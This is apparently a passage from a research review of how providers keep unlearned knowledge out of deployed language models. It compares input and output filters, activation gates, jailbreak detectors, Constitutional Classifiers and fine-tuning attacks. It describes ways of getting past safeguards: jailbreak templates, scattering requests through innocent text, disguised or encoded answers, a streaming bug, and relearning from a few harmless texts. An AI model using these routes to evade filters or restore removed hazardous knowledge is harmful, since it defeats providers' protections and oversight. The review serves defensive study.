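Deletion requests keep arriving after a model goes into service, and a filter that works for two authors might fail for a hundred. Pan and Wang built a sequence of 20 requests from TOFU, each covering five authors, and kept the remaining 100 authors as a retain set. After each request, they tested the filter again on all the earlier ones. Adding later rules never changed the refusal rate for an earlier request by more than about two percentage points. By the end, the filter had 400 rules. It refused about 98% of the questions about forgotten authors and 5% of those about retained authors, up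 from 2% after the first request. Each group had 2,000 questions, so the filter missed about 50 questions it should have refused and wrongly refused about 100.

The 0.6% in the table is a better estimate of ICCU's rate of wrong refusals than the 7.5% from the shorter sequence of three requests, because it covers only authors nobody had asked to remove. The 7.5% is the share of the first request's retain set that ICCU refused after all three requests. That set contains everything outside the first request, so 360 of its 3,960 questions (9.1%) are about authors whom the later requests removed, and refusing those questions was correct.

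A customer whose innocent question is wrongly refused gets no answer, but a question the check should have caught goes to the original model, which has unlearned nothing and can answer in full. ICCU also lets a request through whenever its software cannot read the verdict of the model that checks the rules. This keeps the service running when something goes wrong, but a provider worried about recovery attempts would want the software to refuse the request instead.

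ICCU's second stage, a rule check, reduces wrong refusals but lets through more of the questions that should be refused. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the distance check alone refused 99.3%, and adding the rule check lowered this to 93.4%. Wrong refusals fell from 5.0% to 3.1% on MMLU, a general exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Whether 3.1% is tolerable depends on how the refusals are spread across subjects. It amounts to about 430 questions, and the average subject has about 250, so a filter with this rate could still refuse nearly everything in one neighbouring subject, such as virology, and be useless to virologists.

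### A gate that changes the computation

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which uses a check to decide when to alter the model's internal computation rather than when to refuse. GUARD-IT is separate from GUARD.

Before deployment, GUARD-IT groups the forget set by embedding, much as ICCU does. For each group it also records the model's average activation at one early layer. When a request arrives, a small separate model computes its embedding, and the software measures how similar this is to the centre of each group. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs unmodified. Otherwise the gate "fires". The system averages the recorded activations of the matching groups and removes whatever they share with the retain set. This leaves a direction *v* that is specific to the forgotten material. The system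 then changes the activation *h* at that layer to

$$h' = (h - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha v \rVert}$$

where α sets the strength, usually 0.2. The subtraction turns *h* away from the forgotten material, and the fraction restores its original length so that later layers still receive a signal of the usual size. The weights never change. GUARD-IT also takes its directions from the compressed model when the provider serves one, so compression does not undo the forgetting as it can with small weight changes.

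The gate provides much of the protection for knowledge the model is supposed to keep. When Turani and colleagues removed both the gate and the grouping and steered every request the same way, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost essentially all its measured ability on that knowledge.

They then attacked the gate on that model, with ten authors and 200 questions to forget. The gate fired on 86% of the forget questions when they were asked plainly, and on 74% when they were wrapped in seven jailbreak templates. The gate also fired on 1% of unrelated inputs. To measure leakage, they scored the model's replies to the wrapped questions against the true answers with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score from the audits. The average score was 0.63 with the gate off and 0.37 with it on.

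That average combines two very different outcomes. The 26% of wrapped questions that did not trigger the gate went to the unmodified model. If those questions were otherwise typical, their replies still scored about 0.63, and the replies to the other 74% averaged about 0.28. Someone trying to recover a fact can also try all seven templates on the same question and needs only one to avoid triggering the gate. Turani and colleagues give the rate across all wrapped questions, but the share of facts with at least one successful template could be well above 26%. They also kept the wording of the question fixed inside each template. In the audits by Rybak and colleagues, a questioner that revised its wording after each reply recovered far more than one that did not, but nobody has tested this gate that way.

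The model can also reveal the information it was meant to forget when the gate does fire. When asked about the novelist whose parents were a florist and a game developer, the steered 8-billion-parameter model gave both jobs correctly, while the smaller models gave vague or wrong answers. As a control, Turani and colleagues replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse, keeping the same gate. Replies to plain questions then had an overlap of 0.72 with the true answers, compared with 0.56 for steering, so the model evidently often answered despite the instruction. A fixed refusal from the software, as in ICCU, would avoid this.

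On the earlier example day, with 20 recovery attempts among 10,000 requests, a gate with these rates would catch about 15 attempts and also fire on about 100 innocent requests. The customers who sent those innocent requests would get no refusal message, and they might not notice that anything had gone wrong, because steered models often produce fluent, plausible but false details.

Turani and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.55 to separate the forget set from ordinary web text, which the gate does well. Questions about other TOFU authors score closer to the cut-off, typically about 0.42, and a few exceed it. When the team replaced the embedding model with a standard word-matching program, the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge was just as good. Paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference to the original gate. These results suggest that TOFU questions, even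 reworded, contain enough distinctive words to identify their subject. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the gate would handle a user who deliberately avoids those words.

### Telling what was in the training data

Turani and colleagues also ran five membership-inference attacks, which test whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on more accurately than other text. They need at least the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which some interfaces return. Before unlearning, all five separated the forget set from unseen text almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.00.

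With the gate active, four attacks fell to an AUC of about 0.25 and the fifth to 0.71. An AUC of 0.25 is worse for the defender than 0.5 because it leaks information. The steering made forgotten text stand out by raising the model's error on it above the error on text the model had never seen, so the attacks now rank the two groups mostly in the wrong order. An attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the ranking and get an AUC of about 0.75. The gate therefore removed about half of the signal, measured as distance from 0.5.

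### Detecting the jailbreak instead of the topic

Other researchers look for signs of an attack in the model's activations, regardless of the prompt's topic. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models, including base models, instruction-tuned models and one whose safety training had been deliberately removed. None had undergone unlearning. They compressed the activations for each prompt into 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them, which separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts well, even in early layers.

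They then used the signal to intervene in the model that had no safety training. For each prompt, the system used every layer to estimate how likely the prompt was to be a jailbreak, and skipped the layers where the estimate exceeded 70%. On a test set of 200 prompts, 78 of 100 jailbreaks failed, and the answers to 94 of 100 ordinary prompts remained intact. Garbled output counted as a failed jailbreak. They did not report how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have worked with every layer in place, so some of the 78 may have failed without the intervention. Most of the 22 that succeeded were prompts that repeatedly told the model to adopt a persona. The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones, and neither set included attacks in which software searches for an effective wording.

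Reading a model's activations takes little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while the model itself needs tens of billions. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, such probes were about as robust as separately trained classifier models when both refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. However, the probes judged the request and the reply together, so the result does not show how well they would do on the request alone. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes a jailbreak score directly from a frozen model's activations, without any training. Neither paper is about unlearned models.

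It is unclear how well any of these detectors would work on unlearned models. Unlearning with RMU deliberately scrambles activations on the forgotten topic, so a detector fitted to the original model might misclassify them. More basically, many recovery attempts are not jailbreaks. An unlearned model may output a forgotten fact when someone asks for it in a different format, and such a request contains no persona or instruction to ignore rules for a jailbreak detector to flag. A topic filter could catch the request if it contains enough clues to the topic.

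### Indirect questions and the stored list

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* includes a request for the name of a leadership author whose father is a civil engineer. To recognise that this question is about a forgotten author, a filter needs information about the father's occupation, which is one of the facts the company agreed to remove. A filter therefore has to hold more of the forget set in some form to handle indirect questions better.

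*REDaCT* (2026) offers some evidence that detectors can handle a milder form of indirect question. A language model wrote new questions that each covered about three forgotten answers sharing a fact or topic. The original model leaked forgotten content in reply to every question. With the system's leak detectors in place, none of the final answers leaked in any of the three forget sets. But a question that spans several facts does not necessarily hide whom it is about, so this result is little evidence about cases like the civil engineer's child.

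The systems differ in how much they store. GUARD keeps the entire forget set, since it blocks phrases taken from the stored answers. A comparison method in *Cortex* (2026) puts a list of the people to be forgotten into the model's instructions. The instructions name real people, such as Stephen King and Warren Buffett, and tell the model to act as though it has never heard of them and to keep the list secret. Anyone who got the model to repeat its instructions would obtain the whole list.

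ICCU discards the questions, and Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover them from the rules and group centres it keeps. However, a rule meant to catch questions about Montenegro but not about other historical novelists has to identify Montenegro, so anyone who reads it learns that the model is supposed to forget Montenegro. GUARD-IT keeps embeddings and activation averages instead of readable rules, but Turani and colleagues still say that the provider must protect this store and that deleting it restores the original model.

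A customer could reconstruct part of the list without access to the store. If the service answers questions about 198 novelists and refuses questions about two, the refusals identify those two. A filter that returns "I don't know" hides them better, but only if the model also gives that answer about novelists who never existed.

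## Experiments with checks on the model's answers

An output check can be run on the model's actual answer, so it doesn't depend on predicting the answer from the question, as an input check does. If the question about the civil engineer's child gets past the input check, a simple program can still find the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa in the reply. A provider would need an output check even if unlearning worked perfectly, because users can put forgotten material back by typing it into the conversation.

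### Facts that return through the conversation

Language models can use information in a prompt that they never met in training, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines unlearning as a way of controlling what a model can do. Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. The developer removes the concept perfectly, but the model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user who explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat can then ask anything about tigers. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* the unlearned one and *x* a question on the forgotten topic, then

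$$\hat{M}(\text{explanation} + x) \approx M(x)$$

Exact unlearning doesn't help, because even a model never trained on tigers can use the explanation. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would lose the concept of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the provider has to keep filtering requests and answers while the model is in use. They expect the filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

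The paper contains no experiments, and it limits its argument to knowledge that a developer considers impermissible, such as how to build a weapon. The argument is weak for personal data, since a user who types in Montenegro's genre already knows it. For dangerous topics, a model that reasons better needs less information from the user, so the problem grows as models improve.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* examined a case between these two, in which the user supplies some facts about a forgotten author and asks for another. The test used the 40 questions about two forgotten TOFU authors. In one version, each question followed two other question-and-answer pairs about the same author. In the other, the user gave two facts in one message and asked the question in the next. The table shows the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between the replies and the true answers.

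| Model | Two answered questions in the prompt | Two facts in an earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Never trained on the two authors | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.251 |

EASE, the method the paper proposes, leaves the original weights unchanged. At each word, it estimates how much the forget set contributes to the model's prediction and subtracts that amount.

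The second row gives the baseline for the others. That model was never trained on the authors but still scored above 0.4, presumably because a wrong answer can repeat much of the question and the supplied facts. Measured from that baseline, as in the audits, SimNPO's score corresponds to about 77% of the original model's knowledge in the first version and all of it in the second. The figures for gradient ascent are about 29% and zero. NPO and EASE scored below the baseline, so their low overlap shows that they avoid the true wording, but not that they match a model without the knowledge. The comparison doesn't include the same questions without the added facts, so how much of SimNPO's leak those facts caused is unknown.

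### Filters on TOFU answers

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether an output check could replace unlearning. They used a Llama-2 model that had learned about all 200 TOFU authors and did not change its weights. A filter then checked each answer and withheld it if it seemed to be about an author the model was supposed to forget.

The experiments compared four filters. Two were language models, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B, which were given the list of forgotten names and asked to say yes or no to whether the answer contained information on any of them. The third was a classifier trained on TOFU, and the fourth searched for the names. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions about forgotten authors for which the system withheld the answer, and the second is the share of questions about other authors that it answered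 correctly.

| Authors to forget | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Trained classifier | Name matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% / 99.8% | 82.5% / 75.3% | 97% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 97.5% / 99.6% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 99% / 99% | 94% / 100% |
| 20 | 92.2% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 21.2% | 97% / 93% | 92% / 100% |

With 10 names on the list, Llama-2-7B withheld nearly every forbidden answer but also about 90% of the permitted ones. Pan and Wang's version for incoming requests, run on a model of the same family, made the opposite error and missed most questions about forgotten authors. A small model given a list and a yes-or-no question is evidently an unstable filter.

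Name matching did well because nearly every TOFU question is about a single author and names that author, and most of the reworded correct answers contain the name too. Its success rate still fell from 100% to 92% as the list grew, or about 32 missed answers out of 400. It would also let through a reply consisting only of "historical fiction". Thaker and colleagues treat the result as a warning about the benchmark and don't recommend matching names in general.

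They assumed that users are "honest but curious", meaning that users ask ordinary questions about forgotten people but don't try to jailbreak the system or revise a question after seeing the reply. The 95% for GPT-4 is therefore the rate at which it stopped accidental leaks, and is weak evidence of how well it would stop deliberate recovery attempts. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it generated the fictional authors in TOFU. A hospital that wanted its model to forget a patient could hardly send the model's answers to another company for checking.

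Checking answers has a more basic limit on WMDP, where the questions are multiple-choice. Each answer is a single letter, so a filter that sees only the answer cannot detect whether the question was about a pathogen or something harmless. Thaker and colleagues had to check the incoming question instead. The same problem arises whenever a user gets a model to reply in a form that means nothing without the question.

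### Checking the request and the answer

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) checks both the request and the answer. A language model first classifies the request. If the request looks forbidden, the system returns a fixed refusal, or a random letter for a multiple-choice question. Otherwise a second model, which has not undergone unlearning, answers and a third checks the reply. If the third model flags a problem, the system uses that feedback to classify the request again, and can then refuse.

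On TOFU, with Llama-3-8B as the checking model, AegisLLM refused between 95% and 98.5% of questions about forgotten authors, while Thaker and colleagues' filter refused between 51% and 65%. With Qwen2.5-72B, the filter refused at least 97.5% and AegisLLM at least 99.8%. AegisLLM's extra structure therefore helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one. The comparison covers only forbidden questions, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

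The WMDP results are evidence about the input check, but they provide almost none about the output check. Accuracy with Llama-3-8B fell from 47.2% to 24.4% on cybersecurity questions and from 70.8% to 25.4% on biology. This looks like nearly perfect forgetting, but any system that answers almost every question with a random letter will score close to 25%. After automatic tuning of its instructions, the request classifier flagged 97.4% of the cybersecurity questions. If the remaining 2.6% had gone to the original model, overall accuracy would have been about 25.6%, close to what Cai and colleagues measured.

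The tuning used a sample of WMDP questions, so the classifier may have learned the benchmark's style. Before tuning, it flagged 67.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Tuning also raised the share of general exam questions it flagged from 5.4% to 8.3%.

Cai and colleagues also tested AegisLLM on jailbreaks from an existing collection. After they tuned it on five examples of each of the 15 strongest attacks, it refused 73% of harmful requests that used those same attacks and let the rest through. The experiment did not include attackers who adapt to the defence, as real attackers would.

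### Whole answers and streamed answers

AegisLLM's output check runs on the finished reply. Most chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a provider that holds back each reply until it is checked makes its customers wait longer to see any of it.

*SentGuard* (2026) compares three ways to schedule a check that takes 36 milliseconds per run, for an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 sentences. Checking once at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until then. Pausing the model after every sentence for a check adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next one adds only 36 milliseconds, for the last sentence, provided that checking a sentence takes no longer than writing one.

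*Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B took 99.2 milliseconds per token, or about 16 seconds for 160 tokens. If the provider checked the full answer before showing it, the user would see an empty screen for all of that time. With sentence checks, the first sentence could appear after about one second. The smaller Llama-3-8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token, or 98 milliseconds for a ten-token sentence, which is still enough time for a 36-millisecond check. If a check runs on every token and is faster than the model, the provider can stop the next token before the user sees it. If the check is slower, the provider can hold text back until it has been checked, and the answer then appears at the speed of the check.

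However fast the check is, a provider that streams answers can't take back what the user has already read. How much this matters depends on the secret. The opening of a long laboratory procedure may be useless without the rest, but Montenegro's genre fits in two words, so the check has to catch the first sentence that contains it.

A streaming check also has to judge an answer before it is complete. Labels in the training data usually cover only whole conversations, and a harmful answer may begin like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the score for a shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a training method that gives most weight to the places where the classifier is most confident of harm. The score can then stay low through a harmless opening and rise when the harmful part arrives. The developers also average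 the score over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't end a harmless answer.

The surrounding software can fail even when the classifier works. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one attacker appeared to beat the whole system because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output check had flagged the answer. That is about 13 sentences at the average sentence length in *SentGuard*.

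### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Sharma and colleagues built their system at Anthropic to protect its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, the "constitution", to produce training examples for two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other scores the answer token by token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. Neither this system nor its successors guarded an unlearned model, but people with money at stake have attacked them for thousands of hours and could revise their prompts after each failure.

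For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on the great majority of questions in a domain. It offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 people took part actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype being tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real service.

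The second version was usable. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, and it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That increase in refusals was measured with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. With the constitution from the first test, which also covered the other kinds of weapon, the second version wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

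Attackers later found two ways around the paired request and answer classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request through a long innocent text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Two attacks that used such disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Anthropic countered both methods by switching to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It can still miss harm that a user spreads over many separate conversations.

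Checking every exchange with a large classifier increased compute by half, so later versions screen all traffic with a method that uses less compute and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's own activations does the first screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The table lists the versions in order, with compute relative to the researchers' own rebuild of the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

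| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

Costs have fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system's overhead is roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

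The gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally weak, and every attempt had the same chance of finding a vulnerability, attackers would still find at most one in the last system about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the target questions changed partway through. Attackers in the final test spent about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme for the previous, two-stage system found none either, but experts outside the programme found several with automated tools and a lot of effort.

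The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% measured in the same set of experiments for the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design. Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop because it compares it with the 0.38% from the 2025 version itself. The 0.05% counts everything the classifier flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, including any real attacks.

Someone who wants one forgotten fact has an easier task than these attackers did. A method that gets a detailed answer to one weapons question and fails on the other seven doesn't count as a serious vulnerability, but a single correct reply about Montenegro would break the company's promise. In the 2025 test, more than 30 reports contained a successful attack on the easiest of the ten questions, and only four on the hardest. Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to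 describe how severe a jailbreak is.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also relies on classifiers, but a flagged request goes to a less capable model and usually still gets an answer. False alarms therefore do less harm, and the provider can tolerate more of them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that at launch the switch happened in under 5% of sessions, counting both real attacks and false alarms, and that an outside bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed that same month to have bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information.

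Anthropic has both tightened and loosened these classifiers. After a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only the one known technique. In biology, Anthropic at first blocked almost every question. In August it rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

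A provider could use the same routing with an unlearned model as the fallback. After a false alarm, the user would then lose only whatever the unlearning had damaged, and an attacker whose request triggered the check would still have to overcome the unlearning.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose an input check misses 26% of recovery attempts, as GUARD-IT's gate did with questions wrapped in jailbreak templates, and an output check misses 10%. Multiplying the two gives a joint miss rate of 2.6%, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

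$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{input misses}) \times P(\text{output misses} \mid \text{input missed})$$

and the last term can be very different from 10%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 260 get past the input check. If the output check misses a tenth of those, 26 succeed. But it misses 100 of the 1,000 in total, and all 100 could be among the 260. Then 10% of attempts succeed, and the input check has stopped nothing that the output check would have let through. In the best case the 100 are all among the attempts that the input check catches, and none succeed.

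The difference affects how many tries an attacker is likely to need. If each try has an independent 2.6% chance of success, it takes 88 tries to reach a 90% chance of at least one success. If each try has a 10% chance, it takes 22.

Two checks fail together when the same trick defeats both. A user who refers to a forbidden subject in code, and gets the model to reply in the same code, may hide both the request and the answer. Two checks that rely on the same list of names will both miss a person if neither the request nor the answer names them. Similar training can also make checks fail together, though less strongly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of two separately trained classifiers were more strongly correlated than those of a classifier and the probe. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all of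 them had been trained on the same kind of data.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers of defense on a sample of prompts from their first test. With only its safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that the input classifier had missed. To tell whether the classifiers' failures were independent, one would also need the rate with only the output classifier.

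Adding a second check can also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, the two together flag between 1% and 2%. The less their errors overlap, the closer the total is to 2%, so choosing more diverse checks improves safety but also makes the system more annoying to use.

The company can estimate how much the two checks' misses overlap by running the output check on the attempts that its input check missed. If the output check misses 10% of them, multiplying the two miss rates was justified. If it misses 40%, both checks miss 0.26 × 0.40, or about 10%, of all attempts. This estimate applies only to attempts like the ones collected, and any statistical guarantee calibrated on past answers has the same limit. An attacker who gets feedback from both checks will look for different kinds of attempts.

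## Experiments on fine-tuning access and who should hold it

Input and output checks protect a model whose weights stay as the provider left them, but a customer with fine-tuning access can have the provider retrain a private copy. In most experiments so far, a small amount of this training has restored much of what unlearning had hidden.

### Why a little training is enough

Unlearning changes only a small part of what a model computes. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a copy of Zephyr-7B that other researchers had unlearned with RMU. Its score on the biology part of WMDP had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9%. Łucki, Wei and colleagues traced the drop to 0.9% of the weights, and removing those weights raised the score to 54.0%. Removing weights can't add knowledge, so most of what the model needed to answer was still in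 the other 99%.

Ordinary training can unintentionally reverse the changes made by unlearning. As the audits showed, most unlearning methods act along the few directions in which a model's internal representations vary most. Many kinds of text share those directions, so training on one text also affects how the model handles others. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in the representations along those directions.

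Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used an artificial example in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* to show that unlearning also leaves associations between words in place. They had a Llama-2 model memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced that pair. Next they retrained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony", so that "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new data. The retrained model produced the pair in all 100 tests if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. A forgotten fact is therefore easier to recover when the model strongly associates it with something harmless.

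### From benign relearning to Wikipedia text

Hu and colleagues called this kind of recovery benign relearning, because the training data is harmless and doesn't contain the answers. They considered attackers who hold the weights and customers who use a provider's fine-tuning service. On TOFU, they retrained a model on what it had forgotten about ten authors, leaving out every question that mentioned a chosen book. If the unlearning had been light, the retrained model named the missing books more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and retraining for more than 40 steps made recovery less successful.

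For WMDP, they trained on general paragraphs based on public articles and then asked the model 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, the original Zephyr averaged 5.9. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered this to 1.7, and relearning raised it to 5.2. Part of the gain may be restored fluency, since the unlearned model often wrote garbled text, which any grader would mark down.

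Łucki and colleagues needed even less data. They trained versions of Zephyr on ten texts from WMDP's retain set, comparing two unlearned models with one that had only been safety-trained to refuse hazardous questions.

| Protection | WMDP biology score before the attack | After training on ten texts | Share of the drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
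| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. With 1,000 texts, all three models recovered fully. The ten texts, which Łucki and colleagues call unrelated, share no answers with the test, but they come from a retain set that covers general biology. The result therefore did not show whether text from outside biology would work as well.

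In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge. They used Zephyr models unlearned with RMU, with another published method called ELM, and with their own method, K-FADE, all of which scored about 30% on biology after unlearning. Each attack trained a model on 1,600 passages, in 200 steps of eight. Training on Wikipedia articles returned the RMU and ELM models to their scores from before unlearning. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better, but none of the three methods withstood training on harmless biology papers.

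These scores may overstate what an attacker gains, because they come from multiple-choice questions, and an attacker who wants instructions needs the model to write sentences. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU model easily relearned to choose the right option but did not effectively relearn to complete sentences on the topic.

Some newer methods resist retraining better. The best variant in Xiao and colleagues' tests combines a new technique with an older one that removes the dominant directions from each training update. It limited the score on cybersecurity knowledge after retraining to 31.6%, compared with 55.8% when neither technique was used. The older technique alone lowered the score to 37.2%, and adding the new one lowered it by another 5.6 points. The new technique alone lowered it only to 52.0%.

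Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tested a defence meant to stop a small Qwen model from acquiring a forbidden capability in later training. After harmless training on economics and then ten passes of attack, the extraction score was 5.1% with the defence and 6.5% without it. The difference is small and comes from a single harmless task. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method and a competing one both did worse after the model was retrained on TOFU's forget set, although this retraining could simply have taught the model the answers again.

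### Refusing fine-tuning or screening the data

A provider can stop customers from recovering unlearned material through fine-tuning by not offering the service. Customers would then lose a way to adapt models to specialised work, such as protein research. Limiting the size of uploads would be less disruptive for customers, but it would hardly help when ten texts are enough to recover the material. Even if customers can't fine-tune the model, the provider's own later training can undo the unlearning.

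A provider can keep fine-tuning available and reject any upload that contains material from the forget set. Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that this achieves little. Training the RMU model on five texts from the forget set raised its biology score to 62.4%, and training it on ten texts from the retain set raised it to 61.6%. A perfect filter for forbidden biology would have blocked the five texts but let the ten through, leaving the attacker with a score only 0.8 percentage points lower.

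A stricter filter could reject anything close to the forgotten topic, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences can matter more than their topic. They made a Llama-2 model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a description. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained requests for full names in the same form as the test, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

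Fine-tuning on questions about other authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, even though they contained the missing names, while questions about other authors restored names within a few training updates. A topic filter would have blocked the questions about the forgotten authors and accepted the ones that restored the names.

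Earlier work found that retraining on topics closer to the forgotten material recovers more of it, and Hu and colleagues' results with name lists fit this pattern. Retraining on gibberish recovered the missing pair in 9% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of women's names and 100% for text ending in "Anthony". Yoon and colleagues argue that one influential benchmark gave the closer topics more training steps. When they gave every topic the same number of steps and took the best result from any point in training, the closer topics largely lost their advantage. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text recovered about as much as text about the books. Taking the best result favours the attacker, but a customer who can save several versions of a model can also pick the best one.

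A provider could screen for form instead. To measure how similar two sentences were, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. The score averaged 0.45 for the questions that restored the names and 0.23 for the others. But a filter on that form would also reject the short questions and answers that many customers upload for ordinary reasons. Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set in many different forms before unlearning, which consistently reduced benign relearning in their tests.

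Commercial filters screen for harmful content, which these datasets don't contain. Attackers who do use harmful examples can disguise them so that each looks innocent. Screening can still catch customers who upload the forbidden documents openly, but it can't show that a model trained on the accepted data is safe to serve.

### Auditing the trained model

The provider can examine the fine-tuned model before giving the customer access to it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, automated this with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read the training data, query the model before and after training, run a test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to anything suspicious in the data, and write short programs. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

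The models had been given safety training but not unlearning, and the attacks aimed to make them answer harmful requests. Egler and colleagues used eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless training jobs, and audited each one 20 times with each combination of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at two false-positive rates.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives |
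|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, then a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% |

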